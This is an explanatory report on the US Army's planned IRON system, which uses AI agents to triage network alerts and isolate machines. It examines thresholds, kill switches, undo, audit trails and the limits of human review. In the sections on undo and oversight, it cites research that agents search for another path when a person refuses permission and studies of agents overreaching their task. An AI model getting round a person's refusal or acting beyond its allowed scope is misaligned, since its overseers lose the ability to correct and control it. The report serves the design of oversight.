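ARCYBER set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026, the month of the Pentagon exercise. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* describes a team of eight to ten civilians and service members. Members of ARCYBER had visited technology experts on the West Coast and were convinced afterward that a small group with no other duties should do the work.

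Eubank said the task force took about 45 days to create and train agents that mimicked how people in the command work. The agents take on specific jobs, such as data engineer or host analyst (someone who checks individual computers for signs of an intruder). Some play the attacker in security tests, and others help with routine staff work, such as writing situation reports.

By August ARCYBER had 17 "agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" searching the DODIN every day, according to DefenseScoop. In the military a mission element is usually part of a larger team, but Eubank did not say how many agents each of the 17 contains, or what they have found. By October the task force had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. Human Cyber Protection Teams search military networks for intruders and help remove them. The agents practise in a sandbox, a closed test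 environment, before they work on the Army's real network under human supervision. The task force also shares its tools with other organisations, including DCDC.

The team has "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, the most capable AI models that companies sell. Eubank wanted to show that ARCYBER could do the work without going to the largest companies, though it still gets some help from industry. He also cited the cost of tokens and a lack of rules for governing AI. ARCYBER hasn't published any comparison with frontier models, so we can't tell whether its agents are less capable or by how much.

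Despite Lexington's progress, the Army may need outside vendors for IRON because the two efforts have different purposes. Lexington's agents mostly do the work of particular specialists, including searching for intruders that no sensor has reported, while IRON would handle the stream of alerts and issue commands to security tools across the network. Maintenance is another likely reason. Connections to dozens of products need repair whenever a product changes, and a team of ten would struggle to keep up on a network with more than a million users. But people who build their own agents learn how those agents fail, and ARCYBER could lose some of that knowledge by buying a finished product.

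The Army could also, in principle, run Crogl's software on the same models that Lexington uses, because the software works with whatever model the customer hosts. Officials have not said whether they plan to do this, or whether IRON would receive an alert when one of Lexington's agents finds an intruder.

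## How is IRON meant to turn an alert into a defensive action?

The Army wants IRON to assess each alert, direct existing security tools to respond and record every action in a service ticket. Public summaries of the solicitation give little more than this outline, and the Army has not published the vendors' designs. But the Army already uses many of the sensors and tools involved, and several companies sell products that do similar work, so outsiders can infer much about how the system would probably operate.

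### From alert to ticket

IRON has to take in alerts "in near real-time", according to a summary of the solicitation in Intelligence Community News, which doesn't give a number of seconds. Sensors from different makers describe the same event in different ways. One may identify a laptop by its name and another by its network address, which can change from day to day. A program therefore has to convert the alerts to a common format, a step engineers call normalisation, and work out which ones concern the same machine. Crogl's software uses AI for normalisation, according to a brief on the company by the analyst firm Intellyx.

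Next, IRON adds context that the alert leaves out, such as a duty roster, the user's past logins or a maintenance schedule. It is supposed to use these facts, as a human analyst would, to separate attacks from false positives.

Before acting, IRON has to compare its certainty with the confidence thresholds that administrators have set for different levels of response. At 70% certainty, they might let it block a single address for an hour but not disconnect a server. It also has to follow policies on what it may do to which machines. A policy could forbid it to isolate any computer in a military hospital's operating theatres, even at 99% certainty. If the action is allowed, IRON sends a command to a PEP, then opens a service ticket or updates an existing one.

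These steps may not happen in the order listed. In the summary, IRON analyses context when suspicious behaviour or conditions "meet specified thresholds", so at least one threshold seems to come before the analysis. That threshold would determine which alerts IRON examines closely, while the confidence thresholds that DefenseScoop describes would determine what it may do afterwards. IRON may well need both, because without the first threshold the AI model would have to read every alert, which would be slow and use many tokens. But if administrators set that threshold too high, the model would never examine a quiet intruder's activity, however good its judgement.

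The solicitation calls IRON a "core decision-making context filter". This is not a standard technical term, but its meaning is fairly clear. IRON would screen out harmless alerts, much as a spam filter screens out junk email, judging each alert by its context as well as the severity rating that a sensor gave it. It would then decide what to do about the remaining alerts, whereas an ordinary filter would leave them for an analyst to read. "Core" probably refers to IRON's place between all the sensors and all the tools.

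Zero trust designs already have a component, usually called the policy decision point, that makes decisions for PEPs to enforce. It normally decides whether to grant access when a user or machine requests it. IRON would act later, after a sensor had detected a problem, and would remove access that a user or machine already had. A mistake at that stage can do more harm than wrongly refusing one person's login.

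The summaries don't explain how IRON would calculate its confidence. A language model can generate a percentage if prompted, but the percentage may not match how often its answers are correct. A separate program could instead compute a score from the evidence, for example by counting how many independent sensors agree. The Army would have to check either kind of score against past alerts with known outcomes.

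It would be safer for IRON to enforce policy with an ordinary program that checks each proposed action against a list of rules than to put the rules only in the model's written instructions. The model may misread its instructions, but it can't override the program's check by mistake. Using a separate program would also fit the combination of a flexible agent with fixed scripts that the solicitation seems to favour.

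### What the sensors record

Endpoint sensors, such as the one on the clerk's laptop, record which programs run and which files they change. Network sensors record which address contacted which, when, and how much data moved. Some also compare the traffic with known attacks, although encryption hides much of the content. A network sensor can often spot a machine that has no endpoint sensor, such as a printer that suddenly starts contacting servers abroad.

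Vulnerability scanners check computers for missing patches and unsafe settings. The department's main scanner is the Assured Compliance Assessment Solution (ACAS), built from products made by the company Tenable. Its results can help IRON judge how serious an alert is. For example, when a sensor reports that someone tried to exploit a flaw on a server, the attempt probably failed if the scanner shows that the server has had the patch for months, but the alert is urgent if the patch is missing.

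The volume of such data is very large. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides shared computing services to the whole department, has asked companies about replacing its Continuous Monitoring and Risk Scoring system, which merges reports from ACAS, Microsoft Defender, Tychon and other sensors. According to DISA's *Amendment 1* (2024), a replacement would need to hold records of 3 to 10 million devices, with an inventory of 500 to 800 patches and applications for each, and take in 2.5 gigabits of data per second, or about 27 terabytes a day. The Army's share would be smaller, but most of this data concerns the condition of the machines, and logs of what people and programs do on them would add to the total.

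The public accounts of Griffin don't mention DISA's system, but the request shows what kind of context a department tool can draw on and where that context falls short. DISA wanted the software inventory updated daily and the results of 200 to 400 compliance checks per device each week. Data that old is good enough for planning next month's patches but less reliable for a system that acts within seconds, because a laptop that an administrator fixed this morning may still appear vulnerable. Sensor reports also conflict, and DISA asked for a way to reconcile reports about the same device that arrive at different times and with different levels of confidence.

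The most useful context for IRON may be a device's purpose. DISA wanted records of each device's role, owner and location, and a measure of risk that reflected how critical the device was to a mission. With these records, IRON could treat a clerk's laptop differently from a server that a unit in the field relies on. But DISA also expected users to find devices not yet assigned to any organisation. An agent working from incomplete records could fail to identify a server's owner, as analysts did in CISA's red team test.

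Panoptic Junction could be another source of alerts for IRON, but officials haven't said that they will connect the two. It analyzes how a system is built, finds the weakest points and directs monitoring tools to watch them, according to the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*.

### Gabriel Nimbus, NimbusAI and GuardianGPT

Gabriel Nimbus, the platform that holds much of the Army's security data, helps the Army defend its networks, monitor users' activity, and hunt for intruders that no sensor has reported. ARCYBER added two AI tools to the platform: NimbusAI, which the Army calls an "intelligent workflow engine", and GuardianGPT, which works like a chatbot. An analyst could ask which machines contacted a certain server last week, and the tools can turn the results into a briefing for a commander.

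No public source links Gabriel Nimbus or these tools to IRON. Connecting them would make sense, because IRON will need login histories and records of past traffic, and building another store for that data would be wasteful. NimbusAI could also find threats and pass them to IRON, which would take over part of the assessment that soldiers now do.

Bypassing the platform also has advantages. Crogl's software can query each source directly, so it doesn't need all the data in one place. This may also be faster, since data often reaches a central store after some delay. A ten-minute delay would defeat the purpose of a system meant to act while an intruder is still on the first machine.

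### The seven functions

IRON's commands must cover seven functions for now. DefenseScoop names only two of them, temporary firewall blocks and patching vulnerabilities. The solicitation's summary gives isolating hosts (computers on the network) and blocking malicious traffic as examples of defensive actions. These four examples may cover only three functions, since a firewall block is one way to block traffic. The public summaries don't name the others.

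The known actions disrupt different things. Isolating a laptop stops all or nearly all of its traffic but doesn't affect other machines. Blocking an address at a firewall leaves the laptop working but stops everyone behind the firewall from reaching that address. If the address belongs to a cloud provider that hosts many websites, the block may also cut off dozens of harmless services. An agent should therefore find out what other services use an address before blocking it for a whole base.

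If IRON wrongly imposes a temporary block and nobody notices, the harm ends when the block expires. This makes temporary blocks suitable as a first response while the agent is still investigating. An agent that makes a dozen queries at five seconds each needs a minute, but the fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's figures moved to another machine in 51 seconds. IRON could immediately block the suspicious connection for ten minutes and use that time to decide whether isolation is justified. The Army hasn't said whether it wants IRON to work this way.

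Patching could be part of a response. Once IRON had isolated a computer that an attacker entered through a known flaw, it could patch the other computers with the same flaw before the attacker reached them. But patching doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, and it may take hours on a large group of machines. A patch often requires a restart and sometimes breaks software that depends on the old version, so administrators usually test patches on a few machines first. Patching is also harder to undo than a firewall block, although the Army wants a function that reverses IRON's commands.

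### Tychon and Microsoft Defender

The solicitation gives Tychon and Microsoft Defender as examples of PEPs. Microsoft uses the Defender name for several products, and DefenseScoop describes the one in the solicitation as an antivirus tool, which would detect and remove malicious files. The Army also uses Defender for Endpoint, which keeps a fuller record of activity on a computer and can isolate the computer.

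Another program can tell Defender for Endpoint to isolate a computer by sending a command through its API. The command identifies the computer, includes a comment explaining why, and specifies full or selective isolation. Under full isolation, the computer loses all network connections except the one to the Defender service. Selective isolation also leaves a few programs connected, such as Outlook and Teams, so the user can still ask for help. Defenders can use the connection to the Defender service to keep monitoring the computer and later release it.

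Tychon is endpoint management software, which lets administrators check thousands of computers at once for things such as a certain file, and change settings or install updates remotely. Tychon would therefore probably handle patching, and Defender isolation, though the reports don't specify which product does what. Blocking traffic for a whole base would more naturally be a job for a firewall than for either product, but the reports don't name a firewall.

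Both products are also on DISA's list of sensors, so the same software could raise an alert and later carry out IRON's response. But an intruder who disables that software on a laptop removes both the sensor and the means of isolating the laptop. IRON would then need another PEP, such as a firewall or the network switch the laptop is plugged into. It would also have to treat missing sensor reports as suspicious, although reports also stop when someone switches the laptop off.

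The Army limits what IRON can do by asking it to work through "established" PEPs. IRON can give only the commands that these tools accept, and only on machines that have them installed. An administrator can limit IRON further by restricting its account on each tool. For example, if the account could isolate laptops but not servers, Defender would refuse an order from IRON to isolate a server.

### How an agent reaches its tools

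The Army requires open API standards. An API is enough for a fixed script, but an AI agent chooses its next step, so its model also needs a list of the available tools and what each one does. MCP, the standard that WWT and Crogl plan to use, provides this list in a common format.

Each tool has a small program, called an MCP server, that gives the agent a list of available operations. Each operation has a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. One might be "get recent logins", which takes a user's name and a number of days. The model reads the list, picks an operation and writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software then passes the request to the MCP server, which translates it into the tool's own API commands and returns the result. The model reads the result and picks the next operation.

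*MCP and the Agentic SOC*, a blog post by Splunk, which sells software for searching security logs, applies this to a suspicious login to a privileged account. The agent gathers the user's recent logins, the machine's importance, related threat warnings, endpoint and network activity, and earlier incidents. An analyst would have to open several programs to collect the same evidence. Splunk adds that an agent with this kind of access is moving from being an assistant to "becoming an operator" and needs to be governed like one.

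Designers can keep those two roles apart by controlling which operations each MCP server offers. An investigating agent might get only operations that read data, while a separate program with built-in thresholds and policies would have permission to isolate a machine. Crogl's product already investigates and leaves the decision to an analyst, so WWT could add such a program without changing how the investigation works. Neither company has described the arrangement it will use, so this is only one possibility.

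MCP also makes it easier to combine products from competing companies. Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI*, a marketing page, says that Google's security agents can use MCP to work with other companies' tools. But some of the Army's older equipment may have no usable API, in which case an engineer must write a custom connector or a person must carry out the command by hand.

### An "ecosystem of agents"

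DefenseScoop describes Griffin's aim as an "ecosystem of agents", which could mean a team of specialised agents under one coordinator or several vendors' products working side by side. IRON's full name includes "Orchestration Node", which suggests a coordinator, but Sok's remark about multiple solutions suggests several products. The Army could also do both by having IRON coordinate agents from different companies.

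In a design with a coordinator, one agent receives the alert and divides up the work. It might ask one specialist agent to examine the laptop and another to search the network traffic, then combine their findings and decide what to do. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, has asked companies for a design like this to test and strengthen its cyber defences. The agency wants a team of agents with their own tools and roles, including one for planning and another for analysis, according to G2Xchange, a site that tracks federal contracts.

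ARCYBER's Task Force Lexington has taken a similar approach. Its planned Cyber Protection Team of agents includes network analysts and analytic support, Lawrence reported, and ARCYBER treats each agent "just like a human operator" with limits on what it may do. Narrow roles make it easier to give each agent only the access it needs. An agent that reads network traffic, for example, doesn't need permission to patch a server. But each handover between specialists takes time and tokens, and the coordinator may accept a specialist's mistaken finding without seeing the evidence behind it.

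Products working side by side would be quicker to buy and easier to compare, but they could interfere with each other. For example, if one vendor's agent isolates a laptop while another vendor's agent is installing a patch on it, the patch fails because the laptop can no longer download it. The second agent might treat the failure as a sign of tampering and raise a new alert. Panoptic Junction could cause more of these conflicts if it becomes able to act on its own findings, as the Army hopes. The simplest remedy would be to send every command through IRON, so that a single program tracks which actions are under way on each machine.

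### A suspicious login, step by step

This example is invented, including its times, percentages and rules, but the tools are real. It assumes that IRON has read-only access to the Army's records and permission to isolate laptops through Defender. At 2:13 one morning, an intruder who controls a workstation on an Army base uses a stolen password to log in from there to a supply clerk's laptop. The password is for the laptop's administrator account, which support staff use for repairs.

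| Time | Step | Data used | Query or command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:13:20 | Defender detects a scanning program on the laptop | The login, the account, the workstation it came from, the program's name | Alert to IRON, rated medium |
| 02:13:30 | IRON links a second alert to the first | A network sensor's record that the laptop has tried to contact 40 machines in ten seconds | None |
| 02:13:35 | IRON adds context | Past logins, the maintenance schedule, the device inventory, the latest vulnerability scan | Four read-only queries |
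| 02:14:10 | IRON judges the alert | The account's last use was five months ago, and there is no maintenance tonight | None |
| 02:14:12 | IRON compares its confidence with the threshold | 96% confidence; isolating a laptop requires 90% | None |
| 02:14:13 | IRON applies policy | The laptop is not on the list of machines that need a person's approval | None |
| 02:14:14 | IRON acts | The laptop's identifier in Defender | "Isolate this machine, full isolation", with a short reason |
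| 02:14:25 | IRON records the action | Defender's confirmation and the results of each query | New ticket, assigned to the analyst on duty |

The laptop loses its connections about a minute after the alert. An ordinary playbook for severe alerts would not have run, because Defender rated this one only medium. The second alert and the unused account led to the isolation, and finding them took most of the minute. If the intruder had moved from the laptop to another machine within 50 seconds, the isolation would have come too late to stop the spread.

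Small changes in the facts would lead to a different action. If the intruder had logged in to a file server that a whole brigade uses, the rules might require 99% confidence for isolation. IRON could then have blocked traffic between the workstation and the server for ten minutes and called an analyst. If the maintenance schedule had shown a repair that night, IRON would probably have closed the alert. If a technician had been scanning the network at that hour but had forgotten to enter the job in the schedule, the evidence would have looked just like the intruder's, and IRON would have isolated the laptop by mistake.

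Isolating the laptop also leaves the intruder in control of the workstation where the login began. IRON has that machine's address from the first alert, so it could repeat the same steps to isolate the workstation. The analyst who opens the ticket still has to find out how the intruder got the administrator password, and change it on every other laptop that uses it.

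## Which decisions stay with humans?

People will set the rules for IRON and will be able to stop or reverse some of its actions, but nothing in the public summaries of the solicitation requires a person to approve an action before IRON carries it out. Officials often say that people remain in charge of the AI agents ARCYBER already uses, and TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions as humans keep control* reported in August that "humans have the final say" over those agents, but these assurances were not about IRON.

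"The final say" could mean any of three powers. If people must approve actions beforehand, the clerk's laptop stays connected until an analyst agrees to isolate it. If they can only stop or reverse actions, the analyst can intervene once IRON has decided to isolate the laptop. If they set policy, an administrator might decide in January that IRON may isolate any laptop at 90% confidence. IRON would be following that policy when it isolates the clerk's laptop in March, but the administrator set it without knowing anything about the clerk, the laptop or the evidence. People could therefore control IRON's policy completely and still learn about every isolation from a ticket after it happened.

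### Thresholds and tiers

Administrators in the Pentagon and the Army must be able to set, adjust and audit IRON's confidence thresholds by hand, DefenseScoop reported. The public accounts mention "higher tiers" of response but don't list them. The tiers could rank actions by the harm a mistake would do, from opening a ticket, to a ten-minute firewall block, to isolating a laptop, to isolating a server that a whole brigade uses.

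Thresholds mainly let people set policy, but they can also let people approve individual actions. If administrators set the threshold for isolating a server so high that IRON never reaches it, IRON can only recommend the isolation and wait for an analyst. Administrators could therefore start the pilot with a human in the loop and, six months later, let the same software act alone by lowering only the thresholds.

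A small change to a threshold can authorise many actions. Suppose that each week IRON estimates a 90% to 95% chance that an intruder controls each of 200 laptops. An administrator who lowers the threshold for isolating a laptop from 95% to 90% authorises 200 more isolations a week without seeing the evidence for any of them. Even if IRON's estimates are accurate, 10 to 20 of these will be mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm is done by isolating a laptop wrongly and by leaving an intruder in control of one. The auditing requirement should at least make it possible to see who changed a threshold and when, so that nobody leaves an emergency setting in place by accident. The Army has not said whose setting prevails if its administrators and the Pentagon's disagree.

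People may also be worse at controlling agents through rules than case by case. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants were randomly assigned to approve an agent's actions individually and others to write a permission policy beforehand. In the initial sample, the policy writers blocked 25 percentage points less "overreach", meaning actions that went beyond the agent's task. Only 16 people in that sample wrote policies, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. Army administrators would have an advantage over these participants because they could test a threshold on thousands of past alerts. Individual approval was also a weak safeguard, since the people who used it approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%.

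### What the kill switch can stop

The Army wants a "master kill switch" that stops pending autonomous actions at higher tiers within seconds. An action is presumably pending when IRON has chosen it but no PEP has carried it out.

The value of the switch depends on how long actions stay pending. In the invented attack on the supply clerk's laptop, IRON assessed the alert at 02:14:10 and ordered the isolation four seconds later. An analyst could hardly have read the alert in that time, let alone checked the maintenance schedule. If IRON had to give notice of an action and wait a minute, the analyst might have time to do both, although the fastest intruders can reach another machine in less than a minute. No public account mentions a waiting period. Without one, the switch would be useful mostly for stopping a long series of actions, such as when an agent has wrongly isolated 30 machines and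 has another 400 in its queue.

The switch would not reconnect the first 30 machines, because it doesn't undo completed actions. It also may not stop every kind of pending action. If it covers only the higher tiers, temporary firewall blocks might continue. One block does little damage, but a thousand in a few minutes could cut off a base as thoroughly as isolating its main server.

A master switch also stops correct actions. During a real attack, an officer who suspected that IRON was wrongly isolating machines at one base would have to either tolerate the mistakes or halt the defence everywhere. Switches for a single base or tool would be easier to use. Administrators could get part of this effect by suspending IRON's account on only one PEP.

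### What an undo can't restore

The undo function must reverse the commands that IRON's agents send to PEPs. Reversing an isolation is fairly simple, since Defender can also release a computer. Removing a patch may require another restart, and it reopens the flaw that the patch closed.

Undoing a command restores a setting but not what people lost in the meantime. Suppose IRON blocks a unit's connection for ten minutes before an analyst reverses the block. Most of the unit's email will only be delayed, because mail servers keep trying to deliver it. But a warning to move before an artillery strike may arrive too late to help, and the unit can't recover a video call it missed. Stanton's example of the infantryman who loses his radio link is about this kind of harm.

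An analyst also can't undo a mistake until someone notices it. A clerk whose laptop is fully isolated can't email to complain, so the first sign may be a phone call the next morning. The analyst who takes the call must then decide whether the laptop is clean, perhaps with no better evidence than IRON had, and releasing an infected one would let the intruder back in.

An agent might also get around the reversal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners decide what to let AI assistants do, notes that agents are designed to look for another path when a person refuses permission. An agent can obey the refusal and still do what the person was trying to prevent. If an analyst reconnects a server while the evidence that led to its isolation remains, IRON might isolate it again or block its traffic at a firewall. A reversal should also create a temporary rule, enforced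 by an ordinary program, that protects the server from further action.

### What the audit trail leaves out

People need an audit trail to use the other controls well, although the trail itself doesn't let them intervene. An analyst has to know which command caused an isolation before undoing it, and an administrator has to know how often IRON was wrong at the current threshold before adjusting it.

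The Army wants a service ticket for "every action taken", according to Intelligence Community News. Dismissing an alert as a false positive might not count as an action. If IRON wrongly dismissed a real attack, humans would have no action to approve, stop or undo, and perhaps no ticket to review. The Army could reduce this risk by logging dismissals and having analysts recheck a random sample.

Such checks are less independent if the reviewers read IRON's reasoning first. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that analysts used in a working security operations centre. The paper warns that the analysts could not independently judge the companion's accuracy because its reasoning had influenced them, and suggests hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets. ARCYBER could do the same for IRON and hide IRON's conclusion until the reviewers have reached their own.

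### What officials have said about human control

Officials' statements look inconsistent until one checks which agents each was about.

| Date (2026) | Speaker or document | Statement | Subject | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August | Pugh | Agents would respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future even autonomously" | Project Griffin | AFCEA |
| 19 August | Eubank | "Humans are all responsible for risk" | ARCYBER's existing agents | DefenseScoop |
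| August | The solicitation | The system must "automatically execute defensive actions" | IRON | Intelligence Community News |
| 12 October | Eubank | "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop" | ARCYBER's existing agents | Ceder |
| Late October | Pugh | The Army will use agents to "securely scale network defense and disruption" | ARDS, including Griffin | Harper |

Only Pugh's August remark describes a human role in Griffin itself, and it is vague. Responding "in conjunction with" an operator could mean that the operator approves every action or only watches. Pugh added that the different levels of autonomy raised policy and legal questions. The statements that accompanied the October awards emphasised speed and did not mention human approval.

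Eubank was firmer, but he was describing the present. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* reports that he also said in August that people were "in and on the loop" every day, and a person on the loop approves nothing beforehand. People can also be responsible for a risk without approving each action, as commanders are for many things that their soldiers do without asking. ARCYBER already plans to give other agents more autonomy. Biddle reported that its contracting documents for ECHOTRIBBLE, a separate attack project, describe agents that "autonomously navigate infrastructures".

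ARCYBER will run IRON, so it could require human approval for every action at first. This would be cautious and would show how often analysts disagree with IRON, but it would also lose much of the speed the Army wants. Eubank seems unlikely to accept it permanently. "It's not just about augmenting the human," he said after the April exercise, according to Axios, and warned that the Army would otherwise fall further behind than it realises.

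Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, said in April that his command would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool", according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). That commitment may apply to IRON, because ARCYBER is part of US Cyber Command, but it would still allow IRON to act unprompted while somebody watches.

### How ARCYBER gives agents more freedom

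ARCYBER treats a new agent much like a new recruit. The agent gets a single work role and a job qualification record, practises in a sandbox, and then goes on a mission "with a human watching", AFCEA reported. Agents check in daily with their human teams. Leaders also meet every day to set limits on what the agents may do and to discuss which risks should be a person's responsibility and which could be an agent's.

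A governance board within ARCYBER decides whether an agent may carry out a task without human intervention, Ceder reported. The board had apparently not allowed any agent to do so by mid-October, since Eubank said all work still had a human in the loop. Eubank expects the limits to loosen as the agents "get trained and learn", and he described working out how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", according to Lawrence.

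Releasing functions gradually is much safer than switching them all on at once. But officials haven't said who sits on the board, what evidence it requires, or whether it will decide on IRON. The evidence matters because a clean record can make an agent look more reliable than it is. Eubank said in October that none of ARCYBER's agents had "strayed". But if an agent has made 300 decisions without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, by a standard statistical rule that divides three by the number of trials. With that error rate, an agent that isolated 50 machines a day would wrongly isolate one every two days on average.

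An agent's past record is also little guide to how it will perform after it has been changed. The developers of the security centre's companion revised its instructions and replaced its AI model during the trial, and IRON's vendors may well do the same. After such a change, the board would have good reason to return the agent to supervised work until it has a new record. Eubank has spoken about removing guardrails but has not said what would lead the board to restore them.

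### More freedom in wartime?

The Army is also considering whether agents should have more freedom when the danger is greater. After the April exercise, Pugh asked whether "the degree of human involvement" should vary with the situation. He suggested the Army might have "a different risk appetite" during a conflict with many attacks than in peacetime, Breaking Defense reported. Eubank said his staff probably needed to work out a "risk acceptance continuum". Neither man announced a policy, and the Army has not published one since.

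A continuum would presumably give the agents more freedom as the threat grows. For IRON, the obvious method would be to change the thresholds, so that isolating a laptop might require 95% confidence in peacetime and 80% in a war. The lower threshold could be justified because a delayed response does more harm when an adversary is trying to disable the network than when a criminal is trying to steal passwords. Analysts would also have less time for each alert in a war, so a rule that requires their approval might mean that nobody responds.

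But wrongly isolating a machine also does more harm in wartime. A server that schedules training in peacetime might coordinate artillery in a war. Lower thresholds make sense only if the harm from missing an attack grows by more than the harm from a wrongful isolation, which could be true for laptops but not for servers. IRON's judgement might also get worse. Units at war move around, connect through new links and log in at odd hours from unfamiliar places, so ordinary behaviour would look more like an intrusion. An agent given more autonomy because it performed well on a quiet peacetime network would have little experience of these conditions.

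Someone would also have to decide when to change the settings. If a cyberattack were the first sign of a conflict, the peacetime thresholds would still apply when the agents' speed mattered most. The military already uses a comparable scale, CPCON, to raise and lower its networks' protection, but the process is largely manual. IRON's thresholds could change much faster if officers had agreed beforehand who may order the change and when it expires.

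The Army could give agents more freedom in wartime only for actions that are brief and easy to reverse, such as temporary blocks, and still require human approval for isolating important servers. It would also need to try the wartime settings in exercises so that their first real test doesn't come during an attack.

### Can a person supervise at machine speed?

Eubank called balancing the risks a "delicate dance" because agents move much faster than people. He said in October that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, a daily check-in covers about three months of human work, which is too much to review closely in a meeting.

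Approving individual actions might be more manageable, because the workload depends on how many actions IRON proposes rather than how many alerts it reads. Crogl's unnamed defence customer handles 60,000 alerts a month, or about 2,000 a day. If an analyst spent three minutes on each proposed action, the reviews would take an hour a day if IRON proposed actions for 1% of alerts, and 20 hours if it did so for 20%. Attacks also come in bursts, as in the April scenario, where they came in "salvo after salvo", so a day's worth of requests could arrive in a few minutes.

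Even a reviewer with enough time may approve too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite signs that it is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Something similar could happen with IRON if approving an isolation takes one click but rejecting it requires an investigation.

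Frequent requests for approval weaken human review. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that they had become less careful over time. They approved familiar prompts without much thought, and when they were short of time they sometimes approved requests without reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents on users' file systems and found that inadequate user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agents' actions were approved automatically, a setting that some people choose because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

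These people were mostly not trained defenders, and expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. The studies that did find it among such experts reported a much weaker effect.

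Military training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy, with members of the public on an identification task. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed trials in which the AI sometimes gave wrong advice. When the advice was wrong on easy trials, the cadets' odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, trust in AI and other differences. The true reduction could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The study also didn't test cyber analysts working long night shifts.

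Even experts sometimes accept wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI help, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Those 38 errors are about 7% of all the assessments, but the rate must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong, because the 560 also include cases where it was right. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

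The best argument for human supervision at high speed is that skilled people can supervise without approving everything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt them more often. Experienced users may be learning where their attention matters. This kind of supervision works if a person can spot trouble in time to interrupt, as when an agent spends an hour writing software. It works much less well when the sequence from alert to isolation takes a minute.

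Together, the experiments suggest that trained analysts can usefully review a modest number of decisions if they have time to look at the evidence, but can't keep up with a rapid stream of requests. The Army would therefore gain most from human approval by reserving it for rare actions that could do serious harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists ways to keep reviewers attentive, including rotating them between tasks, having them regularly work without AI, and monitoring for low-quality approvals. Requests could also help reviewers by showing which services an isolation would interrupt and whether its effects are reversible.

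AWS already sells some of the necessary software. Its Bedrock Agents can ask a person to confirm an action, or hand control to a person who can change the details or add information before the action goes ahead. With the second option, an analyst could replace a proposal to isolate a server with a narrower block. AWS hasn't said whether IRON will use Bedrock Agents.

Such a decision takes time, because the analyst may have to find out who owns the server and phone that person. Blocking the suspicious connection for ten minutes would give the analyst some time, but at three in the morning, or during a large attack, the block may expire before anyone answers. Administrators would have to decide in advance whether IRON should then isolate the server, extend the block or let the traffic through.

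## Can agents tell attacks from false alarms at a bearable cost?

Suppose the Army's sensors raise 100,000 alerts a day, and 50 of them come from real attacks. An agent that recognises 95% of the attacks and misjudges 1% of the harmless alerts would catch about 48 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms (1% of 99,950). Under 5% of the alerts it flagged would be attacks. If it isolated a machine each time, it would wrongly isolate about 1,000 machines a day.

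Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When attacks are rare, the agent's accuracy on harmless alerts matters far more than its accuracy on attacks. Even if the agent caught all 50 attacks, under 5% of the alerts it flagged would be real attacks. For four in five flagged alerts to be real, the agent could misjudge only about 12 harmless alerts a day, or one in 8,400.

These numbers are invented because the Army has not published its own. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on using teams of agents for triage, says security centres often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. It cites research in which nearly 99% of alerts were false positives, and industry reports that put the share at 40 to 45%. That share strongly affects how many of an agent's flags are correct. If 99% of the 100,000 alerts were false, leaving 1,000 real ones, about half of the same agent's flags would be correct.

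### When a doubtful alert is worth acting on

An agent can be right to act on an alert that is probably false, if acting does little harm. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is a real attack, *D* the harm of acting wrongly, and *L* the loss that acting would prevent if the attack is real. Acting does an average harm of (1 − *p*) × *D*, and doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average. Acting is better when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, which rearranges to:

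*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*)

The table applies this to isolating a machine. The values are invented, and one unit is an afternoon of one person's work.

| Machine | Harm if wrong (*D*) | Loss prevented (*L*) | Isolate above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's laptop | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Command-post server on a quiet day | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| The same server during a battle | 1,000 | 200 | 83% |

An important machine doesn't always need a high threshold, because an intruder can also do more harm there. The server's threshold rises in battle because the staff directing the fighting depend on it, and losing it would hurt them more than the intruder would. If the intruder were about to shut the server down anyway, *L* might be as large as *D*, and the threshold would fall to 50%.

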